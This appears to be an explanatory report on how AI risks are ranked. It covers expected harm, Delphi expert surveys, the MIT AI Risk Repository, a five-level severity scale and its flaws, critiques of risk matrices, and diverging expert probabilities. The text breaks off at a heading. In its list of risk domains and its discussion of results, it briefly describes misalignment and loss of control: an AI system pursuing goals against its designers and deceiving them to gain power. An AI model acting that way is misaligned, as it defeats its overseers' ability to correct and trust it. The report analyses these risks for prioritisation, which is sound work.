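# Ranking the risks of advanced AI by severity, irreversibility, urgency and neglect

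## What it means to rank AI risks

The risks of artificial intelligence include chatbots that give false medical advice, attackers who use AI to build weapons, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Ranking these risks means ordering them by priority, so that a government, company or charitable funder can decide what to work on first and how much to spend on it. Stakes-weighted prioritisation ranks risks by how much could be lost, taking into account the probability of each harm, its severity and whether it could be undone.

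### Risk, severity and expected harm

The word "risk" has several meanings, and people who argue about AI often switch between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates the main ones with tobacco. Lung cancer is a risk in the sense of an unwanted event that may happen. Smoking is a risk in the sense of the cause of such an event. A smoker's risk of dying early from smoking is a probability, about 50%.

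*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) offers a definition from engineering that suits ranking. It treats a risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and the damage it would cause, and the risk is the whole list. The paper distinguishes a risk from a hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. Similarly, an AI model that could help someone design a pathogen is a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place.

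Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, on a stated scale such as deaths or dollars. Probability is how likely the harm is within a stated period, the time horizon. (A 10% probability means little until someone adds "within five years".) Expected harm combines the two. For each possible outcome *i*, multiply its probability *p* by its severity *x*, then add up the results:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \times x_i$$

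Suppose that over the next five years an AI system has a 10% chance of causing 100 deaths, a 1% chance of causing 5,000, and an 89% chance of causing none. The expected harm is 0.10 × 100 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 10 + 50 = 60 deaths. Most of that comes from the outcome with only a 1% chance. If the probability is per year and the damage is in euros, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, expected harm is in euros per year.

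This use of "risk" to mean expected harm is fairly recent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and some analysts now accept no other. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading. Sixty expected deaths could mean sixty certain deaths or one chance in 100,000 of six million deaths, and few people would regard those as the same situation. They preferred a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage. The curve is clearly a better description of a risk, but it is harder to use for ranking because two curves that cross have no natural order. Whoever ranks them must decide how much weight to give the extreme outcomes. Some people respond by handling high-stakes risks separately from manageable ones, whose harms are bounded and recoverable enough for institutions to learn from.

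Kaplan and Garrick also addressed the criticism that any such list leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. They proposed adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like the rest. For a technology as new as advanced AI, that category may deserve a good deal of weight.

### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts can't calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, as they can with car crashes, so the probability has to mean a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick make this precise with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they are that a coupon drawn blindfolded will be numbered 632 or less. Most published probabilities for severe AI harms are judgements of this sort, and they depend on whom the researchers asked and how they asked.

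One way to ask experts is a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which they see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity keeps an expert's fame from swaying the group, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements caused only by a misread question. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes early trials at RAND, a US research institute. Opinions usually converged, mostly between the first and second rounds, and accuracy also improved where the experimenters could check the answers. Nobody can yet check answers about harms that are years away, so agreement within a panel is weaker evidence than it looks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2025 Delphi study, the largest cited here.

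Other researchers turn to superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on past forecasting questions. The label comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the winning strategy was to pick the top performers each year and put them together in elite teams, which stayed accurate across hundreds of questions. The organisers could later score the answers to those questions. Forecasters have much less chance to learn from mistakes when the questions are about unprecedented disasters, and it is uncertain how far their skill carries over.

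### The risks under comparison

A ranking needs a list to work on. The one in widest use in this report's subject is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers built by collecting other people's classifications of AI risk. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, sort the entries into seven domains, which they divide further into 24 subdomains. An example from each domain:

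- Discrimination and toxicity: an AI system treats people worse because of their race or gender.
- Privacy and security: a model memorises someone's personal data and leaks it.
- Misinformation: a chatbot gives a false answer by accident, and the user acts on it.
- Malicious actors and misuse: a criminal uses AI to write cheaper and more effective malware.
- Human-computer interaction: a user relies on a chatbot in a medical emergency that it cannot handle.
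- Socioeconomic and environmental harms: employers automate jobs, and inequality grows.
- AI system safety, failures and limitations: a system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers, and deceives them to gain power. This domain includes loss of control, along with plain unreliability.

The database held 1,725 risks from 74 classifications by the journal version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI risk repository* (2026). Most of those classifications covered only some kinds of risk. In the earlier edition, Slattery and colleagues found that the average document touched on 8 of the 24 subdomains and that none covered them all, so a ranking based on any single document would have left out some kinds of risk.

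The 24 subdomains also mix outcomes, such as environmental harm, with causes, such as competition between AI developers. Competition hurts nobody directly, but it makes it more likely that some company releases an unsafe system, and the resulting damage falls under other subdomains. Some subdomains also overlap. An AI system that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon fits equally well under malicious use and under "dangerous capabilities" in the system safety domain. Kaplan and Garrick wanted categories that exclude one another, so that no event would appear twice. With the MIT list, adding up the expected harms of all 24 entries would count some deaths more than once. Comparing one entry with another is safer, provided the reader remembers that a cause and its effect may both be ranked.

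### Why anyone ranks them

Money, skilled staff and political attention are all limited. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for organisations that build or use AI, warns that trying to eliminate every negative risk "can be counterproductive in practice", because some failures will happen whatever anyone does, and an organisation that expects otherwise wastes scarce resources. NIST therefore asks organisations to treat the highest risks most thoroughly and lets them do less for low-risk uses. Where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it says development and deployment should cease until the organisation can manage them. NIST leaves it to others to decide how much risk is tolerable.

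*Risk management* (2018), standard ISO 31000 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers risks of every kind. An organisation sets its criteria, analyses each risk, compares the results with the criteria, and writes a plan that includes the order in which risks will be treated. Saeri and colleagues summarise this as ranking by likelihood-weighted impact, or expected harm, but the standard is less specific. ISO lists likelihood, consequences and "time-related factors" among the things to consider, and leaves each organisation to decide how to combine them. It also warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe. NIST is updating its own document, and the next edition of the ISO standard, *Risk management* (2026), was at the committee-draft stage in January 2026.

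Both were written for use by a single organisation, which limits how much they help a government or a funder. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. A company can follow the standard and still rank a lawsuit above a harm that falls mostly on people outside it. Someone ranking risks for a whole society has to give harm to those people full weight.

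### Four questions that need separate answers

When people call an AI risk a priority, they may mean that it is severe, irreversible, urgent or neglected. These qualities don't always occur together. NIST writes that the highest risks call for "the most urgent prioritization". That is sensible enough for a hospital with a faulty product already in use, since the biggest problem is probably also the one to fix today, but across the whole range of AI risks, the biggest are not always the most urgent.

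Which risk is worst? This asks how much could be lost. Expected harm is the usual measure, though some people go by severity alone.

AI risks can be ranked by how acute they are. A risk is acute if it has a substantial probability of causing severe harm within a stated short period, such as two years.

A risk is urgent if work on it must begin soon to be effective, regardless of when the harm would arrive. A distant harm can be urgent if protection against it takes long enough to build.

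A risk is underappreciated if it gets less attention or money than its stakes warrant, relative to other risks. Even an enormous risk may not be underappreciated if spending on it is also enormous.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A country faces three AI risks. A drug-dosing tool that hospitals will start using in a year may contain a systematic error. Attackers may use AI to black out the electricity grid in winter. Operators may lose control of the AI systems that will run the supply of food and medicine ten years from now. Each disaster can happen only once, and only deaths count as harm.

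| | Dosing error | Blackout | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 2,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability within 20 years | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| Expected deaths over 20 years | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Probability within 2 years | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Earliest possible harm | 12 months | 18 months | 10 years |
| Time needed to build protection | 1 month | 18 months | 9½ years |
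| Latest start that beats the harm | in 11 months | today | in 6 months |
| Yearly spending | $0.5 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| Yearly spending per expected death | $500 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

By expected deaths over 20 years, loss of control is the worst risk, followed by the blackout and then the dosing error. Ranking by acuteness reverses that order. If "severe" means at least 1,000 deaths, the chance of severe harm within two years is 30% for the dosing error, 5% for the blackout and 0% for loss of control.

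The most urgent risk is the blackout, because protecting the grid takes exactly as long as the country has. Loss of control comes next, ahead of the dosing error, because the last useful date to start work on it will pass by the end of the year, even though the harm is a decade off. An official who called it "not urgent" because nothing can happen for ten years would be confusing urgency with acuteness, and would miss that date.

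The dosing error is the smallest of the three risks and the most neglected. It receives $500 a year for each expected death, compared with $1,000 for loss of control and $5,000 for the blackout. Whether the next dollar is best spent on it also depends on tractability, meaning how far a given amount of effort would reduce the risk.

Two of these rankings depend on choices that are easy to miss in a table. Shortening the horizon for expected harm from 20 years to two changes the figures to 600 deaths for the dosing error, 2,500 for the blackout and zero for loss of control, which drops from first place to last. The neglect ranking depends on how the stakes are measured. If the country decided that a death from loss of control should count more than twice as much as other deaths, because nobody could undo the disaster afterwards, loss of control would overtake the dosing error as the most neglected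 risk, even if spending and probabilities stayed the same.

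## Comparing deaths, money and lost rights on one severity scale

Every harm in the invented country was a death, which made its three risks easy to compare. Real AI risks also cost money, damage power grids and take away people's rights, and many would do several of these at once. Comparing the severity of discrimination and cyberattacks means deciding how much of one is as bad as a given amount of the other. The 2025 Delphi study ranked AI risks using one five-level scale for ten kinds of harm, so any flaws in that scale would also affect its ranking.

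### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues, a team based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert needed either two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance or safety research, or three substantive contributions to the field. The largest group worked at universities, and nine worked at frontier AI companies. The team approached 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design.

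The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and again in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 took part in all three rounds.

The risks were the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If specialists in one field worry more about their own subject than specialists in another do about theirs, their risk will rank higher for that reason alone.

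For each risk, an expert had 100 points to spread over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Forty points on "severe" meant a 40% chance that the risk would cause severe harm within five years. Spreading points let people express uncertainty, which a single rating would have hidden. The team considered three years too short, because experts might think only of current systems, and feared that ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty for little benefit. The results below assume business as usual, in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no AI-specific measures. (The experts also rated a scenario with cost-effective measures.)

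### Ten kinds of harm, five levels

The team adapted its scale from work by Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT, and from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET separates tangible harms, which people can observe and verify, from intangible ones such as bias or a loss of privacy. The scale's columns for tangible harms have numbers for most levels, while those for intangible harms rely mainly on descriptions.

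| Kind of harm | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1–99 casualties | Up to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | Regional disruption, critical services fail | Regional to national collapse | Continental to global collapse |
| Property damage | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
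| Financial loss | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Environment | Long-term or ecosystem-level damage | Ecosystem collapse, extinction of species | Continental devastation to global ecological collapse |
| Toxic or malicious content | Harassment or incitement affecting thousands | Mass radicalisation, social unrest | Breakdown of society, such as civil wars |
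| Differential treatment | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Systemic oppression on a global scale |
| Human and civil rights | Violations affecting thousands | Near-total suppression, affecting up to millions | Complete abolition, or catastrophe across continents |
| Democratic norms | Systematic voter suppression | Authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
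| Privacy | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Larger breaches, up to society-wide loss of privacy | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Below these, "minor" covers injuries without deaths and losses of up to $1 million, and "negligible" covers anything smaller.

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied whenever a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A 20% chance of catastrophe therefore means a 20% chance that harm reaches the top level in at least one of the ten columns. The rule doesn't add harms together, so a disaster that is severe in five columns gets the same rating as one severe in a single column.

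### The risks that came out highest

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Catastrophic" means that by late 2030 the harm reaches level 5 in any column of the scale, such as over one million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
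| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within this group means very little. Three of the means are equal to two decimal places, and all five intervals for catastrophic harm overlap. The intervals reflect only the variation among experts' answers, so they would be just as narrow if the whole panel were mistaken.

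In all, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by the same definition. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, which at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, because they never asked about the joint probability and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Some of the 18 also overlap or cause one another. The 10% line is only a reference point for comparing risks, and the team notes that small changes to the scale could push some risks across it.

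### Is authoritarian lock-in as bad as a million deaths?

The scale puts authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, at the same level as one million deaths. Saeri and colleagues admit that the two may not be equally severe, and suggest that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths.

The ranking depends heavily on how many deaths a lock-in is judged to be as bad as. Suppose that every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks kills one million people, and that every catastrophe from power centralisation is a lock-in. If a lock-in is as bad as one million deaths, the experts' probabilities give an expected harm of 210,000 deaths for weapons and cyberattacks and the equivalent of 180,000 for power centralisation. If a lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, the same probabilities give power centralisation an expected harm equivalent to 18 million deaths, more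 than 80 times that of weapons and cyberattacks.

The top level also has no ceiling. An accident that kills 1.1 million people and the extinction of more than eight billion are both level 5, though the second is several thousand times deadlier. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 21.5%, if any, the experts assigned to human extinction.

The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes an earlier use of this scale, in a tool that rates each reported AI incident on the same ten kinds of harm. The paper does "not assert equivalence" between levels in different categories, and the tool doesn't need it, because each incident gets a separate rating in every category. But when experts have to pick the highest level across all ten categories, their answer assumes that the levels are equivalent.

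A scale made for incidents has another drawback when applied to whole risks. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* warns that rating single incidents misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. The Delphi experts had to rate inequality and unemployment on a scale originally made for incidents. The Delphi study suggests that its thresholds may be easier to picture for security disasters than for gradual social change, which could lower the ratings of slower risks.

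The published probabilities combine all ten kinds of harm. One alternative is to publish a separate probability for each kind and let readers apply their own weights, but that would have meant asking experts up to ten times as many questions in a survey that was already long. An easier fix would be to ask each expert which kind of harm they had in mind when they gave points to "catastrophic".

### The gap in the money column

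The scale's "severe" level ends at a financial loss of $10 billion and its "catastrophic" level starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. One expert asked in a written comment which level to choose for a loss in that range.

The gap resulted from a late change to the catastrophic threshold, which the team first set at $10 billion. Six experts who talked through their answers while testing the scale thought this was too low, since some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, which is also the lowest that other work on global catastrophes tends to use. They decided against adding a sixth level to fill the gap because it would burden the experts too much. Extending "severe" up to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

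The underlying problem is that the money column climbs more slowly than the deaths column. "Severe" covers 100 to one million deaths, a factor of 10,000, but only $100 million to $10 billion, a factor of 100. Dividing the money threshold by the deaths threshold shows how the implied price of a death changes:

- at the bottom of "substantial", $1 million for one death
- at the bottom of "severe", $100 million for 100 deaths, which is again $1 million each
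- at the bottom of "catastrophic", $100 billion for one million deaths, or $100,000 each

The original $10 billion threshold would have implied a value of $10,000 per death, so raising it made the scale more consistent. Keeping a value of $1 million per death would have required a threshold of $1 trillion.

One expert pointed out that, under the low threshold, it would count as catastrophic if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each were out of work for a year. They would lose $100 billion in pay, but society as a whole might be flourishing. Few people would say that loss is as bad as a million deaths.

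Experts also disagreed about the period over which to count losses. In written comments on cyberattacks, fraud and false information, experts gave the catastrophic threshold as "$20b per year", presumably $100 billion divided by five. One expert wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceed it. On that reading, the catastrophe has already begun and its probability is close to 100%. An expert who pictured a single $100 billion disaster would give a much lower number, and both answers would go into the same average. The average doesn't show whether experts were sharply divided or broadly agreed. For false information, the published mean from 71 raters was 12.8%. If nine of them had answered 100% and the rest zero, the mean would be 12.7%, and it would be about the same if all 71 had put the chance at about one in eight.

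It was also unclear what to compare the harm with. One expert described a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, so fewer of them get transplants and more die waiting. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover, the expert couldn't tell from the survey's definitions whether to count all of those deaths or only the difference from the number expected under that alternative. The same question arises for almost every AI system that replaces something worse, and it matters most for the everyday harms in the middle of the scale.

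### AI welfare and animals

One of the 24 risks is AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems can suffer and that people will mistreat them. None of the ten columns covers harm to an AI system. The survey's instructions were to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate".

The 48 people who claimed expertise on this risk did not agree about what they were rating. One thought the risk was more than 99.999% likely to come to nothing, but that otherwise people might instantly cause AI systems far more suffering than all factory farming has ever caused. Another thought current systems very probably have no welfare to harm, and worried instead about harm to humans from people who believe otherwise. An average of their two ratings would not measure the severity of either harm.

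Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and cautioned that its low ratings don't show that experts think it unimportant. However, it is still one of the 24 risks counted in "18 of 24". The safest reading is that the study ranked 23 risks and left AI welfare unranked.

The scale counts animals only indirectly, as species that might go extinct, parts of an ecosystem or someone's property. If AI-managed farms made life much worse for billions of chickens without endangering a species or costing anyone money, the harm would be negligible on this scale. The authors accept that they probably undercount risks to animals. Anyone who thinks animal suffering matters in itself should treat the results as a ranking of harms to humans.

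### What an average severity hides

The study's main ranking uses mean severity. Each level has a number from 1 to 5, and the mean weights each number by the probability *p* that experts gave to that level:

$$\text{mean severity} = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the results, gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of being negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Scoring these levels from 1 to 5 gives a mean of 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55. The scores are labels, not amounts of harm, so the mean is not expected harm. Going from 3 to 4 adds as much to the mean as going from 4 to 5, whatever the difference in deaths.

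Two risks can tie in a ranking by mean severity even when one has far more expected deaths. In an invented example where both risks can only kill people, Risk A is certain to cause substantial harm, so its mean severity is 3.0. Risk B has a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe, so its mean severity is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0. Risk A kills at most 99 people. Risk B has a 50% chance of killing at least one million, so its expected deaths are at least 500,000, over 5,000 times as many.

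Something similar happens in the real results. False information is in the top five, but misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, is not. Yet misalignment's chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual was about 17% (calculated from the figures for the mitigation scenario), compared with 12.8% for false information. False information scores higher because experts put more of its probability on the middle of the scale. For a reader worried mainly about level 5 disasters, misalignment should rank higher.

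The means are also close together because level 3 requires only a single death anywhere in the world within five years. One expert gave "minor" harm no points for competitive dynamics, citing a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. When many experts treat level 3 as almost guaranteed, most of the scale goes unused and the remaining differences look tiny. The mean for dangerous capabilities is 3.49, only about 1.5% higher than the 3.44 for false information, but its chance of catastrophe is 68% higher (21.5% against 12.8%).

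For high-stakes decisions, it is better to rank risks by the probability of catastrophe, although this has all the problems of defining "catastrophe". It also ignores everything below level 5, which would be a serious omission for a health ministry choosing among risks that each kill a few thousand people. Another option is to give the higher levels much larger numbers. If the levels were numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, risk A would score 25 and risk B would score 313. These scores still greatly understate the difference in deaths, but they put the two risks in the right order.

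Those five numbers come from research on how people read risk charts. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, which found that labels that multiply at each step helped participants understand a scale whose real steps were unequal. Labels of 1 to 5 can lead readers to assume that the steps are equal. Even experts can misread unequal scales. In a survey the paper cites, 56% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary scales.

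### The dispute over risk matrices

MIT FutureTech plots mean severity along the bottom of its chart and the chance of substantial or worse harm up the side, and describes risks in the top right-hand corner as needing immediate attention. This counts probability twice, because mean severity already includes it. The chart resembles a risk matrix, a grid widely used by companies, hospitals and governments. They give each risk a category for likelihood and another for severity, then read off a priority such as low, medium or high.

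Cox (2008) argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also argues that their categories are too crude to allocate money well, and that the ratings depend on subjective judgements, so two people may reach opposite conclusions about the same risk.

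A numerical example shows how matrices can reverse the true order of risks. Put frequency and severity on scales from 0 to 1, call anything below 0.5 "low", and let risk be frequency times severity. Cox considered hazards for which higher severity goes with lower frequency. Suppose the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 is low on one scale and high on the other, so the matrix rates it medium. Its risk is 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as large. In this example every medium-rated hazard has a lower risk than every low-rated one, so a manager would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

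The more common AI harms tend to be less severe. Chatbots give wrong answers every day and mostly do little damage, while the worst disasters that people fear have never happened.

It is less clear how often the reversal occurs in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the criticism using Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix put infections whose calculated risks differed by a factor of 1,000 in the same low-risk category, but it still ranked the real infections in the right broad order. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. The paper concluded that the problem is real but had limited scope in this case, and that organisations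 should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. The test was undemanding because none of the 12 infections fell into the higher risk categories, where many AI risks would fall.

*What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) accepts all of Cox's points but still defends matrices. Talbot, a practitioner who helped build a risk-assessment platform that includes matrices, argues that no tool ranks every pair of risks correctly, that a matrix only has to show which risks need attention, and that whether a risk is third or fourth on the list rarely matters. Most of the flaws arise when people use a matrix without clear definitions or a separate look at costs and benefits.

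This is a reasonable defence for an office manager with a day to sort forty small hazards, but it is weaker for catastrophic risks. Talbot advises rating the worst *credible* outcome of a hazard and ignoring far-fetched ones, such as a fatal fall on a wet kitchen floor. With AI, people disagree about which outcomes are credible, so anyone following this advice would have to settle the main argument before ranking the risks. Talbot also wrongly claims that adding the likelihood and severity scores gives the same priorities as multiplying them. A risk scoring 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity ranks above one scoring 2 and 3 if the scores are added (6 to 5), but below it if they are multiplied (5 to 6). This choice can change the ranking of the unlikely disasters that AI researchers argue about most.

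*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Vatanpour and colleagues reply, in effect, that many organisations lack the data, and that they know of no good substitute when nobody knows beforehand how often a harm occurs or how bad it is. The Delphi study falls between these positions. Its experts gave actual probabilities, which most matrices lack, but only for five preset levels, which lose much of the detail about deaths, dollars and rights. Asking directly for estimated deaths and dollars would avoid much of that loss. Someone would still have to judge how much rights and democracy are worth, and it would be better to state that judgement openly than to leave it implicit in the rows of a table.

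Even a correct ranking can be a poor guide to spending. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list until the money runs out may fail to pick the best set of projects when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. Suppose the two top-ranked AI projects both depend on companies keeping their models safe from theft, so that one break-in would ruin both. A cautious funder might do better to pay for one of them and a lower-ranked project that would still work after a theft.

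## Why expert panels give such different probabilities

The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% by late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than one million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or harm the scale treated as equally bad. Other well-informed groups have given figures from 0.01% to 70% for various AI disasters, and anyone who ranks risks by expected harm has to multiply severity by one of these numbers. Much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded and who was chosen to answer them, though some comes from real disagreement about what AI will do.

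### The other panels

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction and runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of Wave 9, the panel's ninth set of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

From June to October 2022, the same institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

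AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest published results are from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. The group ran the survey again in 2024 but had listed no results on its blog as of January 2026.

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked 4,260 researchers about their concerns. They published the answers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* in March 2026.

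The smallest group is also the most worried. In February 2026, organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for their estimates before the event, and 59 agreed to share them publicly.

| Panel | Who answered | Outcome | Answer (median unless marked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 2025 | Experts on this risk | Level 5 harm from dangerous capabilities by late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
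| Wave 9, 2026 | AI experts | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% |
| | Superforecasters | The same | 70% |
| | The public | The same | 35% |
| | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% |
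| | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| UCL survey, 2024 | AI researchers | Existential risk is the "one thing" that most worries them | 3.4% of answers |

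### A bigger disaster with a higher probability

The Delphi study and Wave 9 seem to contradict each other. In Wave 9, the median estimate was a 62% chance that the event would happen by 2050 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, though multiplying two medians is only an approximation. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure, 21.5%, to a disaster with 20,000 times the death toll, from just one of 24 risks. Any disaster that kills a million people also kills 50, so no one could consistently have given both answers if both surveys had counted only deaths.

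Deaths were only one of ten columns on the Delphi scale. A total surveillance state or a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust would reach level 5 even if no one died, but neither would count in Wave 9. The Delphi definition of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion and political strategy, so the experts presumably considered such harms.

Intangible harms are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In a separate Wave 9 question on authoritarianism, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, now two, to stay about the same until 2040. Even with rapid AI progress, the forecast chance of four or more was only about 25%. People who believe that probably don't expect global democratic collapse by 2030.

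The Delphi study and Wave 9 both used a $100 billion threshold, but Wave 9 asked about a single event. The Delphi question, which appears in MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over five years. An expert could interpret that as the sum of many smaller losses, which would make the threshold far easier to reach. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progress is slow. Filling in the missing years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, cybercrime would be a catastrophe on the Delphi scale, even if no single event was large enough to count in Wave 9.

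The two panels also considered different futures. The Delphi experts gave their figure on the assumption that nobody adds any AI-specific protection. Wave 9 forecasters were asked what they actually expected, and many of them expect governments to act. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Saeri and colleagues report that when the Delphi experts assumed cost-effective measures instead, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. That is below 16%, but still high for one risk among 24.

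Another difference is that the Delphi study published means and Wave 9 published medians. A few very high estimates can raise a mean a lot. Five experts who answered 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 85% would have a mean of 21.4% and a median of 5%. The Delphi answers may well have been this lopsided, since Saeri and colleagues say that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, and list dangerous capabilities among the risks with more disagreement. The team has made its data public, so anyone can calculate the medians.

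The remaining explanation is that the Delphi raters were more worried about AI to begin with. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists may be especially concerned about their own subject. They wanted specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to compare 24 technical risks, and they expected this choice to make the probabilities somewhat less accurate.

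Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so the size of each effect is unknown. The averaging and the money column seem the most likely explanations, because either could account for the whole gap even if the experts agreed about AI. Asking the Wave 9 panel the Delphi question, one column at a time, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

The threshold affects the order of the risks as well as the numbers. Wave 9 forecasters most often expected their event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, with deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. The Delphi top five includes weapons and cyberattacks but not plain unreliability. A possible reason is that ordinary accidents can kill 50 people but rarely a million. The order also changed with the threshold in the 2022 tournament. Its superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely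 than AI to kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

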